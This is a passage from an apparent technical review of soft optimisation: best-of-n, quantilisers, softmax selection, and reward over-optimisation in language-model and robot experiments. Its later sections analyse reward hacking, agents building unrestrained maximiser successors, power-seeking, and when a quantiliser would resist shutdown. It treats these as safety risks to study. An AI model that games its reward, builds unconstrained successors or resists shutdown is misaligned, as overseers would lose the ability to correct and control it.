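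Sriraman and Block prove that best-of-n with the right n is optimal when measured by win rate, up to constant and logarithmic factors, meaning that no other rule that draws and scores samples can have a much better worst case. But too large an n can still do harm, because the possible error grows with n.

Their remedy is to take N draws and pick one at random from the top N/M, which is the sampled form of a quantiliser with q = 1/M. The possible error now depends on M, not N, so extra draws only bring the rule closer to an exact quantiliser. With ε = 0.01, the best M is about 7, which guarantees a win rate of 86 per cent when N is large.

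Sriraman and Block say that the variant provably eliminates reward hacking. This is true only in that its guarantee doesn't get worse as N grows. Setting M too high can still cause over-optimisation, and they acknowledge that M needs tuning. They expect ordinary best-of-n to remain the usual choice where people don't need this protection.

Win rate and average true value can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose that options are worth their rank, from 0 to 1, except that the top 1 per cent are disasters worth −100:

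| Rule | Win rate | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 50% | −0.5 |
| Best-of-2 | 66% | −1.3 |
| Best-of-10 | 82% | −8.7 |

Best-of-n has its highest win rate at about ten draws, but any selection lowers the average true value. The win rate counts a disaster as one lost comparison, however bad it is. It is therefore a suitable measure for choosing between summaries of a document, where a poor pick does little harm and only comparisons may be available, but not for choosing actions that could cause serious damage.

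Huang and colleagues' results are compatible with Sriraman and Block's because they use different measures. Rare, very valuable answers make best-of-n worse than the chi-squared rule on average true value, but they hardly affect the win rate. Sriraman and Block show that the chi-squared rule can be worse than best-of-n on win rate, by an arbitrarily large factor.

### Lowering doubtful scores

All these limits apply to the score as a whole. If a chooser can tell which individual scores are doubtful, lowering those first may allow it to select strongly among the rest.

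Ideally, the chooser would use the corrected estimate that Smith and Winkler recommend, but this depends on the chooser's prior and error model. A team at the AI Safety Camp research programme warns in *AISC team report soft optimization Bayes and Goodhart* that the estimated prior and error model are themselves a proxy, and that maximising according to mistaken beliefs brings back the problem of over-optimisation.

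An early practical method was to train several reward models and compare their scores, as Coste and colleagues (2023) did in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. The chooser can use the lowest score, or subtract a penalty for disagreement between the models. This works to the extent that the models make different mistakes. If each model's error has a variance of 1 and any two models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five models reduces the variance to 0.6, and averaging more cannot reduce it below 0.5. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) reported in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

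*From Curiosity to Caution* describes a method, called caution, that needs only one reward model. It trains a small second network on ordinary answers from the language model, without true labels, to predict the reward model's internal representation of an answer. The network predicts poorly when an answer is unlike its training answers. The method subtracts a penalty proportional to the prediction error from the reward model's score, then picks the answer with the highest adjusted score.

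The researchers trained it on answers to GSM8K questions and tested it on three sets of problems, using up to 512 answers per question from a small language model. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Selection by | GSM8K: peak | GSM8K: 512 draws | MATH-500: peak | MATH-500: 512 draws | BBH-Hard: peak | BBH-Hard: 512 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
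| Reward model with penalty | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the penalty raised peak accuracy by 3.3 percentage points and accuracy at 512 draws by 9.6. The paper's text gives gains of 4.2 and 15.5 per cent, but these are relative increases, and the larger one compares the method's peak with the reward model's result at 512 draws. According to the text, accuracy also kept improving with more draws, but the table shows a small fall after the peak.

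On the two harder sets, choosing the most typical answer worked better than combining typicality with the reward model's score. The scores were misleading on those sets, especially on BBH-Hard, which contains difficult reasoning tasks from outside mathematics, and no setting of the penalty can make misleading scores useful.

When the second network learned to predict the output of a random network instead, the penalty didn't raise the peak. A larger predictor also did slightly worse than a small one, apparently because it predicted the features of unusual answers well too.

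In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. That answer ignored the required format, so some of the improvement may come from favouring properly formatted answers. The penalty measures how unusual an answer is, not how wrong its score is. It could therefore reject an original solution, and it would probably miss a flaw that ordinary answers share, such as needless length.

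The penalty's weight also has to be chosen. On GSM8K, accuracy at 512 draws was 71.2 per cent with no penalty, 76.0 per cent when the penalty made up 40 per cent of the combined score, 81.0 per cent when it made up 80 per cent, and 79.8 per cent with the penalty alone. Setting the weight too high therefore reduced accuracy far less than setting it too low. The best weight will differ between tasks and reward models, and finding it still takes some labelled answers.

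## Hard and soft selection compared under different errors

Best-of-100 and a random draw from the top half differ in how strongly they select for high scores and in how their picks are spread across the ranking. Adjusting selection rules so that their picks have the same average score rank removes most of the difference in strength. The damage from an error in the proxy score then depends mainly on where in the ranking each rule's picks fall.

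### Three rules with an average rank of 0.95

Let every option's true value equal its score rank. Three rules then have an average rank, and so an average true value, of 0.95:

- A random draw from the top 10 per cent, whose ranks run evenly from 0.9 to 1.
- Best-of-19, whose average rank is 19/20.
- Softmax on rank with β = 20, whose average rank is 1 − 1/20, apart from a tiny correction.

Now suppose every option above rank c is worthless. Averaging true value over each rule's picks gives

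draw from the top tenth: 5 × (c² − 0.9²), or 0 if c is below 0.9

best-of-19: 0.95 × c²⁰

softmax: exp(−20 × (1 − c)) × (c − 0.05)

If the top 1 per cent is worthless, c is 0.99. The draw gives 5 × (0.9801 − 0.81) = 0.851, best-of-19 gives 0.95 × 0.818 = 0.777, and softmax gives 0.819 × 0.94 = 0.770. The table also includes two wider flaws, and results for best-of-100 and no selection.

| Rule | No error | Top 1% worthless | Top 10% worthless | Top 30% worthless |
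|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.500 | 0.490 | 0.405 | 0.245 |
| Draw from the top tenth | 0.950 | 0.851 | 0 | 0 |
| Best-of-19 | 0.950 | 0.777 | 0.115 | 0.001 |
| Softmax, β = 20 | 0.950 | 0.770 | 0.115 | 0.002 |
| Best-of-100 | 0.990 | 0.359 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |

When the flaw is narrow, the draw does best because it caps the probability of picking any one option. Worthless options make up 10 per cent of its picks, compared with 17 per cent under best-of-19 and 18 per cent under softmax, which both give the very highest ranks nearly twice as much weight. Best-of-100 does far worse because most of its picks come from the top 1 per cent.

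Softmax is a soft rule, but it does slightly worse here than best-of-19. KL divergence doesn't predict the ranking either, since it is 2.30 for the draw and about 2.00 for both softmax and best-of-19.

The draw from the top tenth is no longer the best method once the flaw covers about 8 per cent of the options. If the whole top tenth is worthless, the draw returns nothing of value, while best-of-19 and softmax each take 13.5 per cent of their picks from lower ranks, where the score is correct.

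If the top 30 per cent of options are worthless, all three rules do far worse than plain sampling from the base distribution. Even best-of-2 lowers the average, from 0.245 to 0.229. A very mild quantiliser, with q = 0.71, still raises it to 0.286, because it discards the lowest 29 per cent of options, which really are poor, without favouring the highest ranks over the middle ones.

The order reverses when errors are normally distributed with the same spread as the true values. If both have a standard deviation of 1, as on the earlier list of 100 options, the draw yields an average true value of 1.24, best-of-19 yields 1.30 and softmax yields 1.31. The highest ranks are now the best ones, so limiting their weight lowers the average by about 5 per cent. This loss is small compared with the loss the draw avoids when the top 1 per cent is worthless.

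### Five answers and two faulty scores

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives a small example in which where the proxy's flaw lies matters more than the selection rule. Wahi chose all the numbers and calculated the results exactly, without running a language model, so the example shows what can happen but not how often.

| Answer | Base probability | True value | Score A | Score B |
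|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Score A overrates the two rarest answers, and score B overrates the most common one. With no selection, the average true value is 0.3085.

Under score A, moderate selection favours the good answer, c, but stronger selection shifts towards d and e. Hard selection by best-of-n peaks at 0.680 with eight draws, then falls to 0.29 with 100 draws and approaches 0.10 as n grows. Soft selection by softmax over all five answers peaks slightly lower, at 0.666, and also over-optimises when β is too high, falling to 0.398 at β = 20.

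A quantiliser does better than best-of-n on these numbers. With q = 0.2 it returns c 80 per cent of the time, d 17.5 per cent and e 2.5 per cent, for an average of 0.7925. Best-of-8 returns c only 55 per cent of the time, because it sometimes returns b and returns d and e more often than the quantiliser does. q = 0.2 suits this example unusually well, since the top fifth consists of exactly c, d and e, but any q between about 0.10 and 0.32 beats best-of-n for every n.

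With score B, every rule that favours high scores does worse than no selection at all. Best-of-2 already lowers the average to 0.18, and any quantiliser with q of 0.5 or less always returns answer a, which is worthless. Softmax also lowers the average as soon as it gives high scores any extra weight. A chooser would need a different score to improve on no selection.

*Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) includes a simulation with the same kind of flaw as score A. The simulated score is inflated for a few low-quality actions that the base distribution rarely produces. When the inflation is large enough, true value rises and then falls as n grows, while the expected score of the chosen action keeps increasing.

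### Hard and soft selection with real reward models

Both hard and soft rules also over-optimise in language model experiments. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) compared best-of-n, soft best-of-n and Huang and colleagues' cautious chi-squared rule. The experiments used three language models with up to 7 billion parameters, four reward models, and sets of maths and science questions with checkable answers, with samples of up to 1,024 answers per question.

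Sampling more answers improved accuracy under all three rules at first. As the number of answers grew further, accuracy under best-of-n and soft best-of-n often fell while the proxy score kept rising. The chi-squared rule avoided most of this decline but stopped improving early, so it gained less when the reward model was reliable. Soft best-of-n still over-optimised when the sample was large and the softmax weights strongly favoured the top scores.

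Hsu and colleagues propose choosing the degree of caution separately for each question. Their method, Best-of-Tails, measures how closely the top scores crowd near the maximum possible score. It moves towards the chi-squared rule when they are crowded and towards softmax when very high scores are rare. In their tests, it reached higher peaks than the chi-squared rule and largely avoided the late decline.

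The results are encouraging, but the method measures only the scores, not their errors. In the matched-rank calculation, the scores have the same distribution whether none of the options, the top 1 per cent or the top 30 per cent are worthless, so Best-of-Tails would select equally cautiously in all three cases. It can work only where scores crowded near the top happen to come with larger errors, and a chooser needs some true labels to check this. It also uses "heavy-tailed" to describe crowded scores, whereas Kwa and colleagues studied heavy-tailed errors.

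### A robot arm with a faulty simulator

An experimenter can compare selection rules under known errors by starting with an accurate scorer and deliberately adding errors to it. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this with a simulated robot arm in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*. They controlled the arm with π0.5, a model from Physical Intelligence that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements.

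The tasks came from the benchmark in *LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). They fall into four groups, in which the robot has to grasp objects in a safe place, work alongside simulated people, avoid obstacles on a table, or avoid hands holding objects. Each group has five tasks at each of three levels of difficulty, which makes 60 cases. Cui and colleagues left the hardest level out of the training data.

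At each decision, the model proposed between 1 and 75 short sequences of movements. A physics simulator predicted the result of each sequence over the next five control steps. Each sequence's score was the average of a task score, which measured progress towards the goal, and a safety score, which fell with each predicted violation of a safety constraint. The robot carried out the highest-scoring sequence and then repeated the process, for at most 200 steps.

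Khattar and colleagues introduced one of three errors into the simulator that did the scoring:

- Position noise: random errors with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres in each coordinate of the predicted object positions.
- Under-responsive arm: the simulated arm reacted too weakly to commands.
- Over-responsive arm: the simulated arm reacted too strongly.

The robot always moved in an accurate simulator, so these errors affected only the choice of movements. The researchers could also rescore each chosen sequence accurately. They ran every case ten times at each setting and counted an episode as a safe completion if the robot finished the task without violating a constraint.

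### Where more candidates hurt

Over all 60 cases, increasing the number of candidates from 1 to 75 helped slightly. Averaged over the three errors, it raised safe completion from 43.8 to 47.0 per cent and lowered the share of episodes with a violation from 10.3 to 9.1 per cent. With an accurate scorer, the same increase raised safe completion to 49.8 per cent and lowered violations to 4.5 per cent. The errors therefore removed about half of the gain in safe completion and most of the reduction in violations.

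In some groups and single tasks, more candidates made the results worse:

| Cases | Error | Candidates | Safe completion | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working with people, hardest level | Over-responsive | 30 → 75 | 82% → 70% | 10% → 18% |
| Table obstacles, easiest level | Over-responsive | 30 → 50 | 34% → 14% | 4% → 16% |
| Table obstacles, easiest level | Position noise | 30 → 75 | 32% → 20% | 14% → 18% |
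| Handing over a soda can | Position noise | 5 → 75 | 50% → 10% | 0% → 0% |
| Placing a banana | Under-responsive | 5 → 50 | 60% → 20% | 40% → 80% |
| Placing a frying pan | Position noise | 5 → 75 | 10% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

Khattar and colleagues picked these examples after seeing the results, and some of the groups overlap. Each task had only ten episodes per setting, so the soda can task fell from five successes to one. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in seven, and searching through many tasks makes finding one more likely.

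The evidence for a decline is stronger in the tasks with people. With 18 runs per case, safe completion in these tasks still fell from 77 to 64 per cent as the number of candidates rose from 30 to 75, but it stayed above 80 per cent with an accurate scorer. The decline for table obstacles with an over-responsive arm weakened in the larger comparison.

Over-optimisation also requires the proxy score to rise. For the frying pan, the chosen actions' average predicted score rose from 0.119 to 0.196, while their accurate score fell from 0.0036 to −0.0014. With an accurate scorer and 75 candidates, the robot completed this task every time. For table obstacles under position noise, the predicted score rose from 0.182 to 0.202 between 30 and 75 candidates, and the accurate score fell slightly. But in the two over-responsive groups, the average predicted score fell as well, so those declines aren't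 clear cases of over-optimisation. The averages also cover different situations at each setting, because the robot didn't reach the same ones.

### Unsafe actions that the scorer believed safe

A scorer can choose an unsafe action for two reasons. It may predict the violation but score progress on the task as outweighing the penalty, which can happen even when its predictions are accurate. Or it may wrongly predict no violation. Khattar and colleagues call this second error a missed unsafe choice, and they counted such choices in the 40 cases at the two easier levels.

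For position noise, the researchers applied a safety-first rule to saved decisions. The rule discards every candidate with a predicted violation, then picks the remaining candidate with the highest task score. It made 95 missed unsafe choices when given the first five candidates at each decision, and 161 when given all 75. For the other two errors, they counted the original rule's missed unsafe choices in separate runs at each number of candidates. These rose from 17 to 50 for the under-responsive arm and from 16 to 42 for the over-responsive one.

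Some of the 66 extra missed choices under position noise may come from difficult decisions at which the rule chose nothing when it had fewer candidates. With five candidates, it found no apparently safe action at 268 decisions, and the researchers excluded those from the count. With 75 candidates, it always found one. Those missed choices would still be a drawback of the larger search if the robot would otherwise have stopped safely, but the study didn't test whether stopping was safe.

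Missed choices were rare, at roughly 1 per cent of decisions even with 75 candidates. They matter because one violation spoils an episode and a stricter filter on predicted violations can't remove them. Soft selection can't detect them either. At best, it picks them less often if they tend to have the highest scores.

### What soft selection changed

Khattar and colleagues then kept 75 candidates and replaced the hard choice with soft best-of-n. For each error, they divided the scores by a single figure, the typical spread among the candidates at a decision, so that β would be roughly comparable across all three errors. They tested β at 0.5, 2, 8 and 16 on all 60 cases. The table compares hard selection with the soft setting they highlight for each error.

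| Error | β | Safe completion, hard → soft | Episodes with a violation, hard → soft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-responsive | 16 | 48.7% → 53.0% | 7.8% → 5.2% |
| Over-responsive | 8 | 47.8% → 52.2% | 9.5% → 7.2% |
| Position noise | 2 | 44.5% → 45.8% | 9.8% → 8.2% |

Soft selection did better on both measures for every error, but the evidence is weak. Each percentage comes from 600 episodes. For the under-responsive arm, the 90 per cent intervals for safe completion are about 45 to 52 per cent under hard selection and about 50 to 56 per cent under soft selection. The intervals also overlap for the other two errors. Overlap doesn't rule out a real difference, but even the largest gain, 4.3 points, is only about one and a half times its standard error.

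The reported gains are probably also too large, because the researchers compared the four values of β on the same cases they used to report the results. If all four had the same true rate of safe completion, the best of them would still appear about 2.1 points above that rate on average. This is the optimizer's curse again, and choosing β on separate cases, as someone could do with HedgeTune, would have avoided it. Some of the gain may be real, but a new test of the chosen settings would probably show a smaller one.

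The best settings for the two faulty arms were also close to hard selection. At β = 16, a candidate that scores one typical spread above another is about nine million times as likely to be chosen, so the rule differs much from hard selection only when the top candidates have nearly equal scores. At β = 0.5, selection lost most of its advantage over the unsteered model. For a faulty arm, the results support a little randomness among near-ties, not a broad draw. The study didn't test a quantiliser, which would have picked at random, with equal probability, from, say, the top eight of the 75 candidates.

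Under position noise, even hard selection with 75 candidates gained only 0.7 points over the unsteered model. The scores apparently contained too little useful information for any selection method to help much.

Unexpectedly, soft selection with either faulty arm completed the task safely more often than hard selection with the accurate scorer (53.0 and 52.2 per cent against 49.8). Chance could explain this, but even the accurate scorer looks only five steps ahead, so its score is still a proxy for finishing the task safely. Randomness may have compensated for that limitation as well as for the simulator's errors. Testing soft selection with the accurate scorer would help to separate these two effects.

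### Reweighting the scores

If an error affects the safety score and the task score differently, changing their weights might help more than softening the selection. Khattar and colleagues adapted a method from *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026). The method combines several scores and fits a weight for each score using a small set of options whose true values are known.

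Wang and colleagues tested the method on multiple-choice questions with an artificial score that picked the right answer at a chosen rate. As the score became less accurate, the fit gave more weight to the language model's own probabilities. When the score was right less than about 40 per cent of the time, roughly the rate for guessing, the fit gave it a negative weight. A reliably wrong score can still be useful because it shows which answers to avoid.

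They also combined the scores of four language models to choose answers to GSM8K maths questions, using 200 questions to fit the weights. Once they had the weights, taking the highest combined score worked slightly better than sampling from the softmax:

| Model that wrote the answers | Softmax on the fitted score | Highest fitted score | Strongest best-of-n baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 | 60.1% | 62.8% | 59.4% |
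| Qwen2 | 64.2% | 66.0% | 63.2% |
| Qwen3 | 76.1% | 76.9% | 75.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | 83.9% | 84.3% | 84.5% |

The differences between soft and hard selection are small, but all four are in the same direction. One would expect this if the weights had corrected much of the error, since randomness can't improve on choosing the highest value when the values are estimated correctly.

The results for the robot were mixed. For each error, Khattar and colleagues fitted one pair of weights for all tasks, then compared it with the original equal weights. Both versions used soft selection with 75 candidates and a nominal β of 16. For the two faulty arms, they fitted the weights on three cases and tested them on the other 57. For position noise, they fitted and tested the weights on the same 60 cases.

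| Error | Safe completion, original → fitted | Episodes with a violation, original → fitted |
|---|---|---|
| Under-responsive | 54.2% → 48.8% | 3.2% → 5.1% |
| Over-responsive | 52.3% → 53.9% | 5.4% → 4.4% |
| Position noise | 45.5% → 47.7% | 8.5% → 9.2% |

The fitted weights succeeded most clearly in the hardest tasks with people under an over-responsive arm. With 75 candidates, the robot completed 43 of 50 episodes safely with the fitted weights, compared with 34 of 50 with the original ones. Results with the fitted weights also kept improving between 30 and 75 candidates, where best-of-n had got worse. But the researchers singled out this group, among others, after seeing the results, and the improvement over all 57 cases was only 1.6 points.

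Under position noise, the fitted safety weight was zero, so selection relied entirely on the task score. The noisy predictions evidently contained too little information about safety to be useful. Safe completion and violations both rose a little.

The worse result for the under-responsive arm may reflect selection that became too soft, more than the balance between the two scores. The fitted weights also changed how sharply the rule selected, because the researchers dropped the division by typical spread. For this error, a given difference in task score had about a quarter of its original effect on the probabilities, and a difference in safety score had about a third. Under position noise, the effect of the task score nearly doubled. Khattar and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison tests the whole procedure, not the weights alone.

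### Scores learned from people's preferences

Deliberately introduced errors make hard and soft selection easy to compare, but an error learned from data may be harder to describe. In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) trained small networks on comparisons between pairs of robot movements and used them to score plans in simulation. Their planner generates 256 noisy variations on a plan from a policy that imitates demonstrations. It then gives each variation a softmax weight and carries out the weighted average, so soft selection here means averaging plans instead of picking one at random.

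The table gives the average true reward for three tasks, one of them with two sets of labels. HalfCheetah uses a simulated running robot, and the other two tasks use a robot arm. An ensemble penalty lowers a score when five networks disagree on it.

| Planner | HalfCheetah | Drawer, artificial labels | Drawer, human labels | Sliding a plate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights (no selection) | 233 | 852 | 852 | 1,051 |
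| Gentle selection | 480 | 707 | 851 | 950 |
| Hard selection | 262 | 504 | 216 | 436 |
| Hard selection, ensemble penalty | 295 | 801 | 261 | 406 |
| Hard selection, perfect score | 980 | 1,090 | 1,090 | 1,139 |

Gentle selection beat hard selection with every learned score in the table. It also beat no selection on HalfCheetah, but on the arm tasks it at best matched no selection. The best amount of selection therefore ranged from moderate to none. In a window-opening task, harder selection helped, raising the reward from 295 without selection to between 375 and 392.

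The ensemble penalty worked only for the drawer with artificial labels. Bakshi and Bose suggest, but have not proven, that the planner in that case was reaching unfamiliar positions, where the networks disagreed, while in the other cases the networks tended to make the same mistakes.

Hard selection using scores trained on human labels never opened the drawer in 20 runs, even though the labeller agreed with the true ranking on 97.6 per cent of the pairs he decided. The likely cause was that he couldn't tell the two options apart in 55 of the 300 pairs. The planner compares many similar plans, so it depends on these close distinctions.

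A score's accuracy on ordinary test data was therefore a poor guide to whether selection would help. One score for the drawer ordered 88 per cent of held-out pairs correctly, but its correlation with true value among the planner's own candidates was only 0.07. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of scorers for robots, likewise warns that testing a scorer on candidates produced without a search overstates its value under optimisation. It adds that no shared benchmark yet measures how easily a search can exploit these scorers.

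Bakshi and Bose estimate the correlation by ranking 100 pairs of the planner's own candidates. If the score and the true value both follow a normal distribution, and the score gives the true order on a share c of the pairs, the correlation is sin(π × (c − ½)). Agreement on 75 per cent of pairs implies a correlation of about 0.71, and agreement on half implies zero. Their rule selects less strongly when the correlation is low and not at all when it is zero or negative.

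With this rule and correctly ranked pairs, the robot completed the drawer and plate tasks in every run and kept 86 to 94 per cent of the imitating policy's reward. But when the person who had labelled the training data also ranked the 100 pairs, the robot opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs, because someone who makes the same errors as the score can't reveal them by checking it. With another person's rankings, it opened the drawer in all 10.

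The study also found that softmax and chi-squared weights gave roughly similar true rewards at the same KL divergence, though the match was loose on some tasks. The chi-squared weights therefore seemed to help mainly by selecting less strongly. In the matched-rank calculation, by contrast, the rule's shape matters a great deal when the worthless options lie in a narrow band at the top. The planner's learned scores may have been wrong across a broader range of candidates, where the shape of the weights would matter less.

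## Tasks with many steps and more capable agents

The simulated robot arm made a long series of choices in each episode, as most useful agents do. A quantiliser can raise the probability of any option by a factor of at most 1/q, but this limit covers only a single choice. When an agent applies the rule at every step, the limits for the steps multiply.

### Ten choices in a row

Suppose an agent makes ten choices and uses a quantiliser with q = 0.1 for each. Each choice can become up to ten times as likely, so a sequence of ten can become up to 10¹⁰, or 10 billion, times as likely.

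Suppose a market crash requires ten particular trades in a row, and human traders make each one a tenth of the time, independently of the others. People then cause the crash once in 10 billion sequences. In the worst case, each of those trades has the top score at its step, so the quantiliser makes all ten every time. If the scores are the same but people make each trade one time in 20, the quantiliser makes each one half the time and causes the crash about once in 1,000 sequences, compared with about once in 10 trillion for people.

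The limits multiply like this only when the harm needs a combination of steps. Suppose one trade is enough to crash the market, and people make that trade once in a million choices. Over ten choices, the risk is at most about 1 in 10,000 for the quantiliser and about 1 in 100,000 for people. The quantiliser's risk is still at most about ten times the human risk, as it is for a single choice, provided that earlier choices don't lead the agent into situations where the dangerous trade is more common.

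An agent can avoid the multiplication by choosing once among whole plans. The table assumes that scores at each of the ten steps are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and are independent of one another, and that a plan's score is their sum.

| Selection | Average total score | Largest multiplier for a ten-step sequence |
|---|---|---|
| None (imitation) | 500 | 1 |
| At each step, q = 0.794 | 603 | 10 |
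| Once among whole plans, q = 0.1 | 660 | 10 |
| At each step, q = 0.1 | 950 | 10 billion |
| Once among whole plans, q = 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 950 | 1.4 billion |

With the same limit of 10, choosing among whole plans scores higher than choosing at each step, but both score far below 950. Most of the gain from step-by-step selection came from loosening the limit.

Strong selection among whole plans also needs a huge number of samples. With q = 0.1, the agent draws about ten plans of ten steps each, or 100 options in all, which is as many as step-by-step selection needs. To average 950, it would have to draw about 1.4 billion plans to find one that qualifies. Step-by-step selection needs fewer samples because it discards a poor start after one step.

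The agent must also predict how each plan will turn out. If chance affects the results, a ranking of single simulated runs partly reflects luck, so the agent has to rank policies, which specify an action for every situation, by their average results. Even five possible actions in each of ten situations give almost ten million policies.

*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* avoids an exhaustive search by assuming more about the hidden cost. In an MDP, or Markov decision process, the chances of reaching each next state depend only on the current state and action. The hidden cost is an unknown penalty in the reward for each step, so it adds up over time. The agent can then base each choice on the current state alone, and an algorithm can approximate the best such policy in polynomial time, so the work doesn't grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact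 quantilal policy*, proved that an exact solution can also be found in polynomial time if the agent discounts future rewards at a constant rate.

A penalty for each step can represent the ten-trade crash only if the state records which of those trades the agent has already made. This is easy if the designer knows which trades are dangerous. Otherwise the state has to record the whole history, and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of steps.

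### A maximiser with few bits

One objection to quantilisers is that they are almost equivalent to a maximiser that can output only log₂(1/q) bits, which is about 3.3 bits for q = 0.1 and 10 bits for q = 0.001.

A program can use pseudo-random numbers to generate a numbered list of options from the base distribution. About a fraction q of the listed options will be in the top fraction q of that distribution, so the first of these will probably appear within a small multiple of 1/q entries. Its position in the list takes about log₂(1/q) bits to write down, plus a small constant. A maximiser that can output only a number of that length can therefore score about as well as the quantiliser.

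Second, suppose the base distribution generates options from random bits, so that any option with an n-bit description has a probability of at least about 2⁻ⁿ. If q is no larger than the probability of the best such option, everything in the top fraction q scores at least as high as that option. The quantiliser then does at least as well as a maximiser limited to options with n-bit descriptions.

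The objector concludes that quantilisation is a way of restricting what an AI system can output, an older idea that safety researchers had already found unsatisfactory.

The argument does show that a small q allows a lot of optimisation. Ten choices at q = 0.1 amount to 33 bits, enough to single out one plan in about 10 billion. Even a few bits can do great harm if they encode a command that starts an existing dangerous program.

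But the argument compares scores, and two rules with equal scores can do very different amounts of harm. Suppose a harmful command takes 10 bits to write, but people issue it once in a billion choices. A maximiser that can output any 10-bit command may issue it every time. A quantiliser with q = 0.001 and a base of human behaviour issues it at most once in a million choices. The second half of the argument doesn't apply to this quantiliser, because it needs a base distribution that makes every short description fairly likely. If the maximiser instead chooses from a list drawn from human behaviour, it is doing best-of-n, which has a similar limit on how often it issues the command.

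The constant also matters when selection is mild. If it is 10 bits, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 can be matched by this argument only to a maximiser with about 13 bits of freedom, which corresponds to a q about 1,000 times smaller. The near-equivalence is therefore not very informative about the settings that a cautious chooser would use.

### Lowering q and building successors

In *Embedded Agency*, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant describe setting q to the score's average error over the base distribution divided by the average error the chooser will accept among the picks, but they ask where either number would come from. They also warn that lower values of q seem to improve performance until there is a sudden failure. This warning is easiest to understand from the position of an operator who watches a limited number of choices.

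Suppose every option is worth its score rank, except that the top 0.1 per cent are disasters worth −100. The operator tries each setting for 20 choices:

| q | Average value if no disaster occurs | Chance of no disaster in 20 choices | True average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 98% | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 96% | 0.55 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 82% | −0.06 |
| 0.02 | 0.99 | 36% | −4.06 |

After lowering q from 0.5 to 0.1, the operator will probably see the observed average rise from 0.75 to 0.95, although the true average has fallen below zero. The expected loss grows smoothly as q falls, but the operator sees none of it until the first disaster, and at q = 0.1 it takes about 300 choices to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing one.

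Demski and Garrabrant also doubt that quantilisation would "tile", meaning that an agent would pass its decision rule on to improved versions of itself or to new agents it builds. A quantilising agent has no special reason to do so. A plan to build an unrestrained maximiser may even score very well, since the maximiser would raise the score further.

A quantiliser's limit on each option's probability gives some protection at first. If people choose a plan that creates a new maximiser once in 1,000 decisions, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 chooses it at most 1 per cent of the time. Over 100 decisions, though, the chance of choosing it at least once can reach 63 per cent. The limit also doesn't apply to anything the new maximiser does.

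This shows only that quantilisers aren't guaranteed to avoid building maximisers, not that they usually would build them. They would be less likely to if people in the base distribution almost never removed safeguards, or if a filter could recognise and reject plans for new optimisers. Theorists have some results on when an agent can trust a more capable successor whose actions it can't predict, but according to *Embedded Agency*, these cover only limited decision procedures, such as satisficers that aim for a threshold of acceptability.

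### Does a quantiliser seek power?

An agent with almost any goal may find it useful to stay switched on, gather resources and keep its options open. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that a similar tendency, to seek power, doesn't require maximisation. Seeking power here means moving to states from which the agent could do well under a wide range of reward functions.

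They illustrate the argument with a choice in the video game Pac-Man. If the player goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he survives and can reach either an apple or a cherry. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. For each, we can ask whether a decision rule is more likely to pick survival or death. The quantiliser in the table gives the three outcomes equal base probabilities.

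| Rule | Survival more likely | Death more likely | Equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the highest utility | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Pick at random among utilities of at least 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Quantiliser, q = 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Quantiliser, q = 2/3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

Under every rule, at least twice as many assignments favour survival as favour death, because survival leads to two outcomes and death is only one. The same holds for softmax, for best-of-n with uniform draws and even for an agent that minimises utility. Turner and Tadepalli call all these rules retargetable, because swapping the utilities of two outcomes also swaps how the rule treats them.

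Their general result for quantilisers has three assumptions:

- The agent chooses from a finite set of options, each of which is a probability distribution over outcomes.
- The larger group of options contains n copies of the smaller group. Each copy comes from swapping some outcomes for others, and these swaps leave the full set of options unchanged.
- The base distribution gives every option the same probability.

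Then, however the designers set the utilities, at least n times as many rearrangements of those utilities favour the larger group as favour the smaller one. The result counts utility functions but doesn't show how likely designers are to choose any of them. Turner and Tadepalli say that their results don't prove that anyone will build unaligned agents that seek power.

Much of the tendency to resist shutdown comes from assigning every outcome the same base probability. Suppose an agent can accept being shut down, or resist and then reach one of nine other outcomes. If all ten outcomes are equally likely, a random choice resists 90 per cent of the time, so selecting from that base distribution is unlikely to remove the tendency.

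A base distribution drawn from human behaviour may be very different. Suppose people in the agent's position would accept shutdown 99.9 per cent of the time, and the nine other outcomes share the remaining 0.1 per cent equally. A quantiliser with q = 0.1 then resists shutdown at most 1 per cent of the time, whatever the utilities are. But with q = 0.0001, any single outcome is likely enough to fill the top fraction by itself, so the quantiliser always picks the highest-scoring one. Nine of the ten outcomes require resistance, so the original tendency to resist shutdown returns.

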